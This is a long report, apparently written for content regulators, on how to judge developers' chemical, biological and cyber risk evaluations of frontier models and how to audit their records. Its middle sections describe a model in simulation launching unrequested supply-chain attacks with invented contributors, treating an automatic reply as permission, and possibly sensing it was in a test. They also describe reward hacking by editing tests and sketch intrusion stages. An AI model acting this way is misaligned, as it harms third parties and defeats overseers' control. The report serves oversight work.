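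Participants in the completed trial attended an average of 37 sessions each, or about 22,600 hours of laboratory time in total. At the same rate, a trial with 700 people, 350 in each group, would need more than 100,000 hours. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies, to estimate the success rate better beforehand, or longer trials, to give more people time to finish, but either would delay the results further.

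The trial ended in August 2025, but the paper did not appear until February 2026. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 that September, and no comparable trial of the 2026 models appears to have been published. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not estimate the worst case well, particularly for models with extra tools.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons:

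- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with the potential for catastrophe.
- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and it did the same for Claude Opus 5 in July and Mythos 5.1 in September. It said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make chemical or biological weapons.

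In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it writes that the model "may cross" the threshold and that it is hard to be fully confident either way. Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold and applies the matching safeguards, including classifiers for biological questions.

Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2, its threshold for new weapons, on 26 May, shortly before it released Mythos 5, according to the change log of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the revision would better track the threat it was worried about, and published a marked-up comparison with the old text. A supervisor should read both versions and ask whether Mythos 5 would also have fallen short of the old threshold.

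### Reaching a judgement without a current trial

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports no laboratory trial with novices, so the company had to combine other evidence. It used a version of the model without safeguards for most of the work, though even that version sometimes refused or performed poorly.

The model took automated tests first. On two long tasks about acquiring a virus, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. In another test, it had two hours to find patterns in unpublished RNA data and design new sequences. It matched the best of 57 people from the American job market who had taken the same test since 2018. Anthropic considers such ability necessary but not sufficient for CB-2. It plans to retire a test related to CB-1 because a high score may not mean the designs would work.

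Automated tests can no longer show that a model falls short once it passes most of them. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion on CB-2 mainly on the judgment of experts, who worked through catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). No expert gave it a 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while the third gave it a 0.

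The experts also said that the model rarely had new ideas and tended to return to the same design. They said it reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and sometimes gave quantities wrong by a factor of ten or presented guesses as facts. People who knew the subject caught these errors more often than people who didn't. A novice could therefore get less from the model than its test scores suggest, as happened in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

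One exercise points the other way. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. Those teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model largely overcame their lack of expertise in this task, which is close to what CB-2 is about. But the task was defensive, there were only five teams, and none had to make its plan work in a laboratory.

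*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent commentary, agrees that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. It objects that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons. Those three disagreed widely, and a moderation team with that much disagreement among three reviewers would normally add more. The commentary also estimates that human participants in the RNA test had between two and ten times the model's resources, so the model might do better with a larger computing budget.

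Their most serious objection is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological evidence, although it had outsiders check other risks. They cite SecureBio's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report as a model. An assessor who could see the non-public data and ask follow-up questions could check the judgement without running a new trial.

The CB-2 judgement is plausible, but the evidence supports a comparison between models better than an absolute claim. Anthropic could show fairly well that Mythos 5.1 was only modestly more capable than Mythos 5. Small improvements can add up to a large change over many models, though, so a supervisor should also ask for a comparison with a fixed reference point, such as a model from a year earlier.

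### The skills AISI asks for

The AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised several jobs in its chemical and biological team in 2026. The table lists the main requirements for one of them, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, which had a deadline of 6 September, with this report's own grades for how well a typical content regulator's experience meets them.

| What AISI asks for | Nearest experience at a content regulator | Carries over |
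|---|---|---|
| A doctorate in virology, microbiology or a related field, or equivalent practical experience | None | Not at all |
| Enough knowledge of AI to discuss evaluations with researchers | Questioning platforms about classifiers and age checks | In procedure only |
| Designing and criticising experiments whose answer nobody knows in advance | Testing age checks, or behavioural research | In procedure only |
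| Assessing biological security risks, including tacit knowledge and practical bottlenecks | Reviewing companies' risk assessments | In procedure only |
| Discretion with sensitive or classified work | Handling illegal images and confidential company data | In full |
| Clear reports for senior decision-makers, including the uncertainty | Writing decisions and briefings | In full, once a specialist has settled the science |
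| Working with engineers, policy staff, security officials and outside scientists | Working with police, academics and specialists in particular harms | In full |

The first row matters most for the virologist's job. AISI wants someone who can tell whether a model's answer is scientifically meaningful or "merely plausible-sounding". Nobody can learn that from a briefing, and a doctorate in another subject wouldn't be enough.

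Testing specialised biological models requires yet another kind of expert. For its *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* role, the AI Security Institute asks for hands-on experience with such models, practical skill in training or evaluating them, and enough knowledge of molecular biology to judge their output. The person hired must also judge whether good results on a computer would hold up in a laboratory. A content regulator's data scientists might have the programming skills, but probably not the knowledge of biology.

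The closest match is the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* job. The programme manager turns researchers' questions into a plan, keeps projects moving and handles technical work with other parts of government, such as the defence laboratory Dstl and the UK Health Security Agency. The advertised requirements include a record of managing uncertain technical work and the confidence to recommend stopping unsuccessful projects. Experience in biosecurity is an advantage but not a requirement. Somebody who has run a technical research programme at Ofcom could reasonably apply, but an enforcement manager with no such experience would struggle.

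Security vetting can exclude people who have all the necessary skills. The virologist must pass Security Check (SC) clearance, which normally requires about five years' residence in the UK, and then Developed Vetting (DV), which normally requires about ten. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sponsors the process, so applicants don't need clearance beforehand. The programme manager also needs SC and may need DV. AISI says that requirements vary by role and that some jobs need no vetting. Its *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* post is open only to UK nationals.

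The American centre, now called CAISI, employs only US citizens. Its chemical and biological team wasn't hiring at the end of September 2026. A regulator planning to use cleared specialists should therefore allow time to recruit and vet them, especially if its current experts came from abroad.

### What content staff can contribute

Content staff know how to consult outside experts without handing over the whole decision, as in Ofcom's red-teaming example about eating disorders. They could organise a biological red-teaming exercise in a similar way, and might have noticed that three chemists were too few. Specialists would still have to choose the scenarios and rate the answers.

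Trust-and-safety specialists can also check whether a safeguard was running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure they could understand without knowing biology. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An auditor could look for such a gap by listing every route to the model and asking for evidence that the classifiers covered each one. It would take a biologist to judge whether any of the exchanges had given real help.

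Experience with harmful material is valuable too, though some habits have to change. Content regulators already limit who can open illegal images, log access and look after the staff who see them. With biological material, the main danger is often what the reader learns. Moderators' guidance usually illustrates rules with realistic examples, but a realistic example of a dangerous biological answer could itself be dangerous. Harmless-looking documents may also reveal more together than separately. After a briefing, content staff can follow strict rules on storing and sharing such material, but a specialist has to decide which documents the rules should cover.

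## Judging cyber risk

Cyber specialists can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, so the ground truth is much firmer than in biology. The hard part is deciding what success in a simulation implies about real networks, which requires knowing how intrusions work and which defences the simulation left out.

### The stages of an intrusion

| Stage | What the attacker does | What may stop it |
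|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Learns which systems and staff the target has | Very little, since much of this is public |
| Initial access | Gets into one machine or account, often with a stolen password or a deceptive email | Passkeys, prompt updates, alert staff |
| Gaining privileges | Turns an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's | Updates, separate accounts for administrators |
| Moving through the network | Uses the first machine to reach others | Barriers between parts of the network |
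| Reaching the goal | Copies data or disrupts systems | Monitoring, tested backups |

Attackers often repeat or skip stages. In a supply-chain attack, for example, they hide malicious code in software that the target already trusts, and the target installs it for them.

As with biological weapons, a model's help matters most at the stage where an attacker would otherwise fail. But a failed intrusion usually sets the attacker back very little, and they can try another company the same day. A low success rate is therefore less reassuring than it would be in biology.

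### From a flaw to a working attack

A vulnerability is a flaw that could let someone misuse software. An exploit is a working method of doing so, and many vulnerabilities never lead to a useful one. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

ExploitBench, one of the tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, measures how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit in five tiers: reaching the faulty code, making it crash or misbehave, gaining limited control of memory, gaining much wider access to memory, and running code of the model's choosing. Astra got full marks. OpenAI warned that the score may be inflated because the model could have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled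 a different one and used that.

An attacker who can run code inside V8 is still in a sandbox, because browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the computer. In a separate test on a real browser, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI's experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack.

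An attacker in a defended network also has to avoid detection. The security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI on a set of short challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, but 52% at evasion. An assessor who saw only the first figure would overestimate the model's chances against a company with a good security team.

### Attackers, defenders and access

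Defenders can use the same models. They have their own software's source code and can search it for flaws without having to avoid detection. After its tests, OpenAI asked Astra to write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and notified the software's maintainers.

Attackers need only one way in, however, and fixes take time to reach users. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. If a model can turn that information into an exploit within hours, a company that installs updates once a month is much more exposed than before. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He acknowledged that his advice was not new, but said following it had become more urgent.

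The balance also depends on who can use the strongest models. A developer can give defenders early access and block attackers for as long as it controls the weights. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the newer gap also applied to Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, anyone could download a comparable model between about January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and the gap may be wider for long attacks than for short tasks. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models.

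### The Last Ones

AISI used to rely mainly on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to find hidden text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI therefore also built cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. GPT-5.5 also finished, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK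 cyber evaluation*. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that AISI tested a later saved version of Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Attempts that finished | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint (May) | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

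A single genuine success shows that a model can complete this attack. A model could also appear to succeed by cheating, so the AI Security Institute reads transcripts by hand to check for it. As far as the institute knows, none of its published results count cheating as a success.

Even the bottom of the April interval is worrying. If the true success rate is 7%, an attacker who makes 30 independent attempts has a nearly 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

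The intervals are too wide to rank the models. The two Mythos versions succeeded in nine of 20 attempts, and if they were equally good, the newer one would still account for at least six of those nine successes about 18% of the time. Other evidence makes an improvement likely. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

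All three intervals apply to one network, The Last Ones, and one computing budget. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

Defences could change the result considerably. Suppose that each of the 32 steps had a 5% chance of raising an alert, and that defenders stopped the attack at the first alert. A model that could complete every step without defences would then succeed about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance per step were 2%, it would succeed about 52% of the time. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside, but couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

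### Zero Energy

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a much harder range, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the goal. The models had to obtain a protected form of an administrator's password, called a hash, from the research part of a fictional company. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

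The 95% intervals are about 74% to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72% to 100% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither overlaps with the April interval for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, although The Last Ones was an easier cyber range.

Press reports of such results can give a model's best run rather than its typical one. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) states that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That was its fastest run, which cost about $50, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports. Even the median run was cheap, since $168 would probably buy only an hour or two of a security consultant's time.

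AISI also listed several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- The models' safeguards were off.
- Automated software protected the machines, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alerts.
- The systems lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal services from the start, though without passwords.
- A group of Windows protections, including one called Credential Guard, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

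An assessor has to work out which of these affected the result. The set-up mistake makes the runs poor evidence about initial access. The effect of omitting Credential Guard is harder to judge because it depends on the route the models took. Credential Guard protects passwords and hashes in a computer's memory, but it doesn't protect the database of hashes on a domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts. Because the goal was to obtain a hash, someone without experience of Windows security might conclude that the omission decided the outcome, and probably wouldn't know to ask which route the models took.

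Although the simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended real one, AISI called the result a lower bound, because better tools, a larger budget or a person steering the model might improve it. Haigh said the results didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

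AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it on first use. AISI plans a new version with better isolation, in which models will start either outside or inside the network. AISI has also found that the length of the narrow cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every few months. It revised its forecasts upwards throughout 2026, but progress still exceeded them.

### Attacks that nobody requested

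In the tests on cyber ranges, the AI Security Institute (AISI) told the models to attack. In September 2026, it reported attacks that GPT-6 Astra carried out without being asked. AISI had reason to look for such attacks because, in an earlier exercise with seven models and 122 runs, agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why one of those models, Claude Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack.

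The September test took place before Astra's public release, in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off. AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at its task, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. Astra then proposed attacking targets outside the scope of the exercise. It chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it and invented people to submit the code. It used some of these fake contributors to make harmless improvements first, to win trust, and others to post comments disputing accurate security reviews.

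GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to specify that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet.

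Astra often asked for permission, which the two older models never did. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because Astra may have behaved differently if it detected that the targets weren't real. It might attack less in real use, where the harm would be real, or it might treat a real network as another simulation. AISI said only that Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

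### Tendency and ability

Testing what a model can do requires different methods from testing what it tends to do without being asked. To measure an ability, testers push the model as hard as they can, and one success may be enough to show that it has the ability. Pushing would distort a test of tendency, so testers instead observe what the model does by itself in many realistic situations. The rate they find applies only to situations like those.

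The 29.2% figure reflects both:

rate of completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

Suppose two models each attempted an attack in 40% of runs (an invented figure). If the first succeeded in 73% of its attempts and the second in 16%, they would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs, almost exactly the rates for Astra and Sol. The gap would come entirely from ability. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activity more often, so its tendency to attack was probably stronger too, but we can't tell how much stronger from the completion rates alone.

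OpenAI's own test of tendency gave the opposite result to AISI's. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both results can be correct, because a model may respect limits in one kind of situation and ignore them in another. But reporting only OpenAI's test would make Astra look much safer than Sol, and reporting only AISI's would make it look much worse.

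The distinction also affects what a regulator should ask for. If outsiders might misuse an ability, the developer can restrict who has access to it. That does little about a model that attacks without being asked, since the user may be a trusted employee with an ordinary task. For that risk, the developer needs better training, secure sandboxes and monitoring that can stop the model. OpenAI's agents did their damage at Hugging Face during a company test, with no malicious user involved.

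### How OpenAI came to rate Astra as Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, sets two conditions for the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model needs to meet only one:

- it can find zero-days of all severity levels and build working exploits for them, in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal.

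Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI decided that Astra might reach this level and tightened its internal controls. It then combined automated tests with work by its own experts and Irregular.

The automated tests included a new version of ExploitBench that used only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better than Sol on these flaws and discovered two zero-days during the test. The experts tested Astra on a widely deployed browser and a hardened operating system. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but couldn't offer ideas. OpenAI says that, in the browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that let a malicious file run commands on the computer when someone opened it. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's rights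 to full control in less than 12 hours.

Irregular's results were more mixed. On FrontierCyber, its test on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that most of the medium and hard challenges also remained unsolved.

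OpenAI's summary of the rating closely follows the first condition. The public evidence for that condition is good on whether Astra can work without human help, but thinner on whether it can break into many hardened systems. OpenAI describes only two targets of its own, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The two testers may have used different budgets or meant different things by "hardened". The Zero Energy runs later provided evidence for the second condition, since AISI gave the models only a goal and saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build tools. However, nobody was defending the network.

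The rating is plausible. But a company might benefit commercially from a reputation for having the most powerful model, so a regulator should examine an alarming claim before accepting it.

To check the rating, an outside reader would need:

- the names and versions of the products, and which protections were on;
- every target that OpenAI tried, including the failures, with the number of attempts;
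- transcripts that show what the human supervisors did;
- the exploits, so that an independent team could reproduce them;
- OpenAI's working definitions of "many" and "hardened".

OpenAI is withholding product names, configurations and technical details because some systems may still lack a fix. That is a good reason for secrecy now, but it will weaken as users install the patches. OpenAI could then publish the standard identifiers of the flaws, which would let other researchers confirm that they were real and serious. It could probably publish the list of attempts and the definitions sooner without helping attackers. The EU AI Office can demand information in confidence before publication, but it would need somebody who can read an exploit.

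A company's threat model is easier for a non-specialist to question. OpenAI's includes a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each threat, OpenAI asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort that attackers need. Content supervisors ask platforms similar questions and could notice if OpenAI had left out a likely kind of attacker, but they couldn't judge whether OpenAI's answers were right.

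### Ofcom's cyber expertise

Ofcom has more cyber expertise than most content regulators because it also supervises the security of telecoms networks. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, it checks whether phone and broadband companies protect their networks adequately. It runs TBEST, a scheme in which security testers simulate real attacks on a telecoms company. In 2026 it worked with AISI and the NCSC on a letter to providers.

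Ofcom's cyber expertise almost certainly comes from telecoms. The Online Safety Act deals with illegal content and the protection of children, and someone could enforce it for years without learning how an intruder moves through a network. The letter is also weak evidence that Ofcom could evaluate a model. AISI tests the models and the NCSC knows the threats, so Ofcom could contribute its knowledge of the companies and authority over them without testing models or assessing threats itself.

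Countries that use Ofcom as a model may not have a regulator with its own telecoms-security specialists. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, for example, has no telecoms-security role, so it couldn't find these specialists in-house. Even Ofcom would have to move them from telecoms to AI, leaving fewer people for telecoms work.

After a briefing, a telecoms-security specialist could judge much of a cyber range's realism, including whether the missing defences mattered. AI engineers would still be needed to bring out a model's full ability. Online safety staff can check only the procedure behind a cyber result, including the number of runs, the safeguards and the scope of the instructions. They need a specialist to say what a success implies. Building a range or deciding whether an exploit works requires different training.

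Astra's simulated supply-chain attack relied on invented people who built up a harmless history and then supported one another in an argument. People who have investigated fake accounts and influence campaigns for a platform know this pattern well, and they could help AISI design realistic fake contributors or help software projects recognise them. A programmer would have to judge whether the code those contributors submit is malicious.

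## Auditing moderation, and reading how a model was trained and deployed

Most supervisors will have to decide how far to believe a developer's account of tests they will never run themselves, such as cyber-range exercises or ratings of a model's answers on virology. Content regulators have the same problem with platforms, and one of their main tools is the audit, in which someone compares a company's claims with its records. Auditors can use much of the same procedure at a frontier developer, but only a machine-learning researcher can interpret some of the records.

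### Carrying out a moderation audit

Suppose a regulator is auditing how a social network decides on user reports of hate speech. The DSA requires platforms to make these decisions in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" way but gives no number to check, so the auditors write down what counts as a wrong decision before they see any data. If they wrote the definition afterwards, the company could argue that they had chosen it to fit the results.

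The auditors then demand the full log of decisions rather than a summary, along with the results of appeals, staffing rotas, the classifier's settings and every version of the reviewers' guidance. They need the old versions because a decision that looks wrong under today's guidance may have been right when it was made. They also compare the log's totals with the company's published figures, which is tedious but worthwhile. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million moderation decisions that eight large social networks had reported to a public EU database in its first 100 days. They checked the records against the networks' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data.

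Next, the auditors draw a random sample of decisions and judge each post again. They shouldn't see what the network decided, because people tend to agree with an answer they've already seen. Two auditors judge each post separately, and a third settles any disagreement.

The auditors also test the controls, the steps meant to prevent or catch mistakes. If the network requires a second reviewer to approve every permanent ban, they might pick 60 bans and check who approved each one and how long that person had the case open. A typical time of four seconds would suggest that nobody was really checking. Even if all 60 approvals look sound, up to about 5% of bans could have skipped the second review, by the rule of thumb used earlier for age checks. The auditors can also submit test reports and track them to see where reports get lost.

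Interviews are more useful once the auditors have found something to ask about. They should talk to reviewers without managers present, because managers may describe the written guidance accurately but not know that reviewers stop using it in busy weeks.

To survive an appeal, a finding has to state the duty, what the auditors found, the evidence and why it amounts to a breach. The company can reply to a draft, and it will usually dispute individual cases. If it persuades the auditors that some decisions they called wrong were right, they should also recheck some of the decisions they passed, because the company has no reason to point out errors they missed. This process can take years. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA in December 2023, sent it preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined it €120 million in December 2025.

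### Twenty wrong decisions in 400

Suppose the auditors judge 400 decisions again and find 20 wrong, an error rate of 5%. A different 400 would probably give a slightly different figure. To find the range of true error rates that fit the result, they can use the Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small percentages:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

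Here p is 0.05, n is 400, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.0543 ± 0.0217, or about 3.3% to 7.6%. If the network makes 10 million such decisions a year, between 330,000 and 760,000 are wrong. The interval would be almost the same for a network that made only a million, because it depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the share of decisions sampled.

If the network had promised an error rate of at most 4%, this sample wouldn't prove it had broken the promise, since 4% is inside the interval. Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point on either side would take about 1,800 decisions. If two auditors each spent ten minutes on every decision, they would work about 600 hours in total.

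An overall rate can also hide a serious problem. Suppose 360 of the 400 posts were in the network's main language and 40 were in a smaller one, and the auditors found seven errors in the first group and 13 in the second. The error rate is 1.9% in the main language and 32.5% in the smaller one (95% interval about 20% to 48%). To study the smaller language properly, the auditors could draw 200 posts from each, then weight the results by each language's real share to calculate the overall rate.

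The interval accounts only for sampling error. If the auditors mistakenly call 2% of correct decisions wrong, a network that made no errors would still appear to have made about eight in a sample of 400.

### Risk assessments and audits under the DSA

Articles 34, 35 and 37 of the DSA set up a yearly cycle of assessment and audit for the very large platforms and search engines that the Commission supervises. Article 34 requires each company to assess the risks its service creates for society, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, health and children. The company must consider how the design of its service, such as its system for recommending posts, contributes to these risks.

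Article 34 also requires an assessment before a company launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU, and in August the Commission made that commitment binding.

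Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks. Article 37 requires them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless it is positive without comments, the company has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to report how it will carry them out, or why it won't. The auditing firm must have proven technical competence. It can't have sold the company other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result.

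Platforms published the first round of audits in November 2024. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist in auditing AI systems, audited Wikipedia. X and several other platforms received negative overall opinions, but failing a single obligation is enough to get a negative opinion, so the overall opinion is a poor way to compare platforms. Some auditors gave no conclusion on obligations that the Commission was already investigating, where an independent view would have been most useful.

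In early 2025, a coalition of civil society groups analysed the first round of risk assessments and complained that platforms had focused more on what users post than on their own design, and had given too little data to show whether their measures worked. An auditor can confirm that a platform covered every risk in Article 34 without establishing that its estimates are right.

Researchers had doubts about the auditors before the first reports appeared. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021), in *Taming the few*, warned that platforms might capture the auditors they choose and pay. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expected traditional audit firms to standardise the work and expected subcontracting and tight deadlines to weaken it. These predictions don't show that any particular audit was wrong. But both concerns apply at least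 as strongly to frontier AI, where fewer firms have the necessary skills and the developers are among their most likely customers.

### How developers train a model

An auditor needs to know roughly how training works to read a developer's records. In pre-training, the model gains most of its general knowledge by learning to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. Post-training then turns it into a usable assistant, partly by showing it good answers and partly by teaching it which of two answers people prefer.

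Post-training now usually includes a large amount of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to fix some software, and the grader checks only whether the software passes its tests. The model fixes the software in 30% of attempts and secretly edits the tests in another 5%. Both get full marks, so one in seven rewarded attempts (5/35) teaches the model to cheat. Developers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI found that it had rewarded such behaviour before the attack on Hugging Face.

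Public descriptions of training tend to be general. Anthropic says it trained Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text written by other models. It then fine-tuned the model to act on the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. Readers can't tell from this description whether a grader rewarded the model for cheating.

### Six questions about a model

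| Question | Records to ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Was the tested version the deployed one? | A dated list of saved versions, with a hash of each | Training after the test can change the model |
| How hard did the testers elicit its abilities? | Tools, budgets, number of attempts and transcripts | After a weak effort, a low score means little |
| What did training reward? | Grading rules and a sample of rewarded attempts | The model may have learned to cheat, or to hide it |
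| Did staff use the model before its release? | The date of first internal use, and monitoring logs | A model can do damage before any customer has it |
| Which safeguards were on? | The settings for each test | Tests without safeguards measure ability, and tests with them measure protection |
| Who could overrule the launch? | The decision record, including objections, and any past refusals | A committee that only gives advice can't stop a release |

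The question of which version of a model was tested often has a complicated answer. Developers save a model many times during training. Anthropic tests several of these snapshots for dangerous abilities, along with a "helpful-only" version that has no safeguards. The Opus 5 system card reports results from the final snapshot with safeguards unless it specifies otherwise. An auditor could list every test in such a card with the version and safeguards it used. If the tested and deployed weights have the same hash, they are the same model. If the developer compressed the model before deploying it, the hashes will differ, and a researcher has to judge whether the compression changed anything important.

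Outside testers' results also depend on which version of the model they had. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final version, the "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to employee use, and from employee use to public use. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. A supervisor should ask when the group and the committee are required to do so. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so somebody there can evidently stop a release, but the supervisor would still want to know who decided and whether anyone had argued for going ahead.

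### Is Opus 5.5 speeding up AI research?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the system card, Anthropic says the model is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research and development, but far from able to replace the company's own scientists and engineers. It also says it sees no evidence in its internal figures of a "sustained" doubling in the speed of its work that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic tracks this because a company whose models greatly speed up the development of better models could outpace its own safety work or any regulator.

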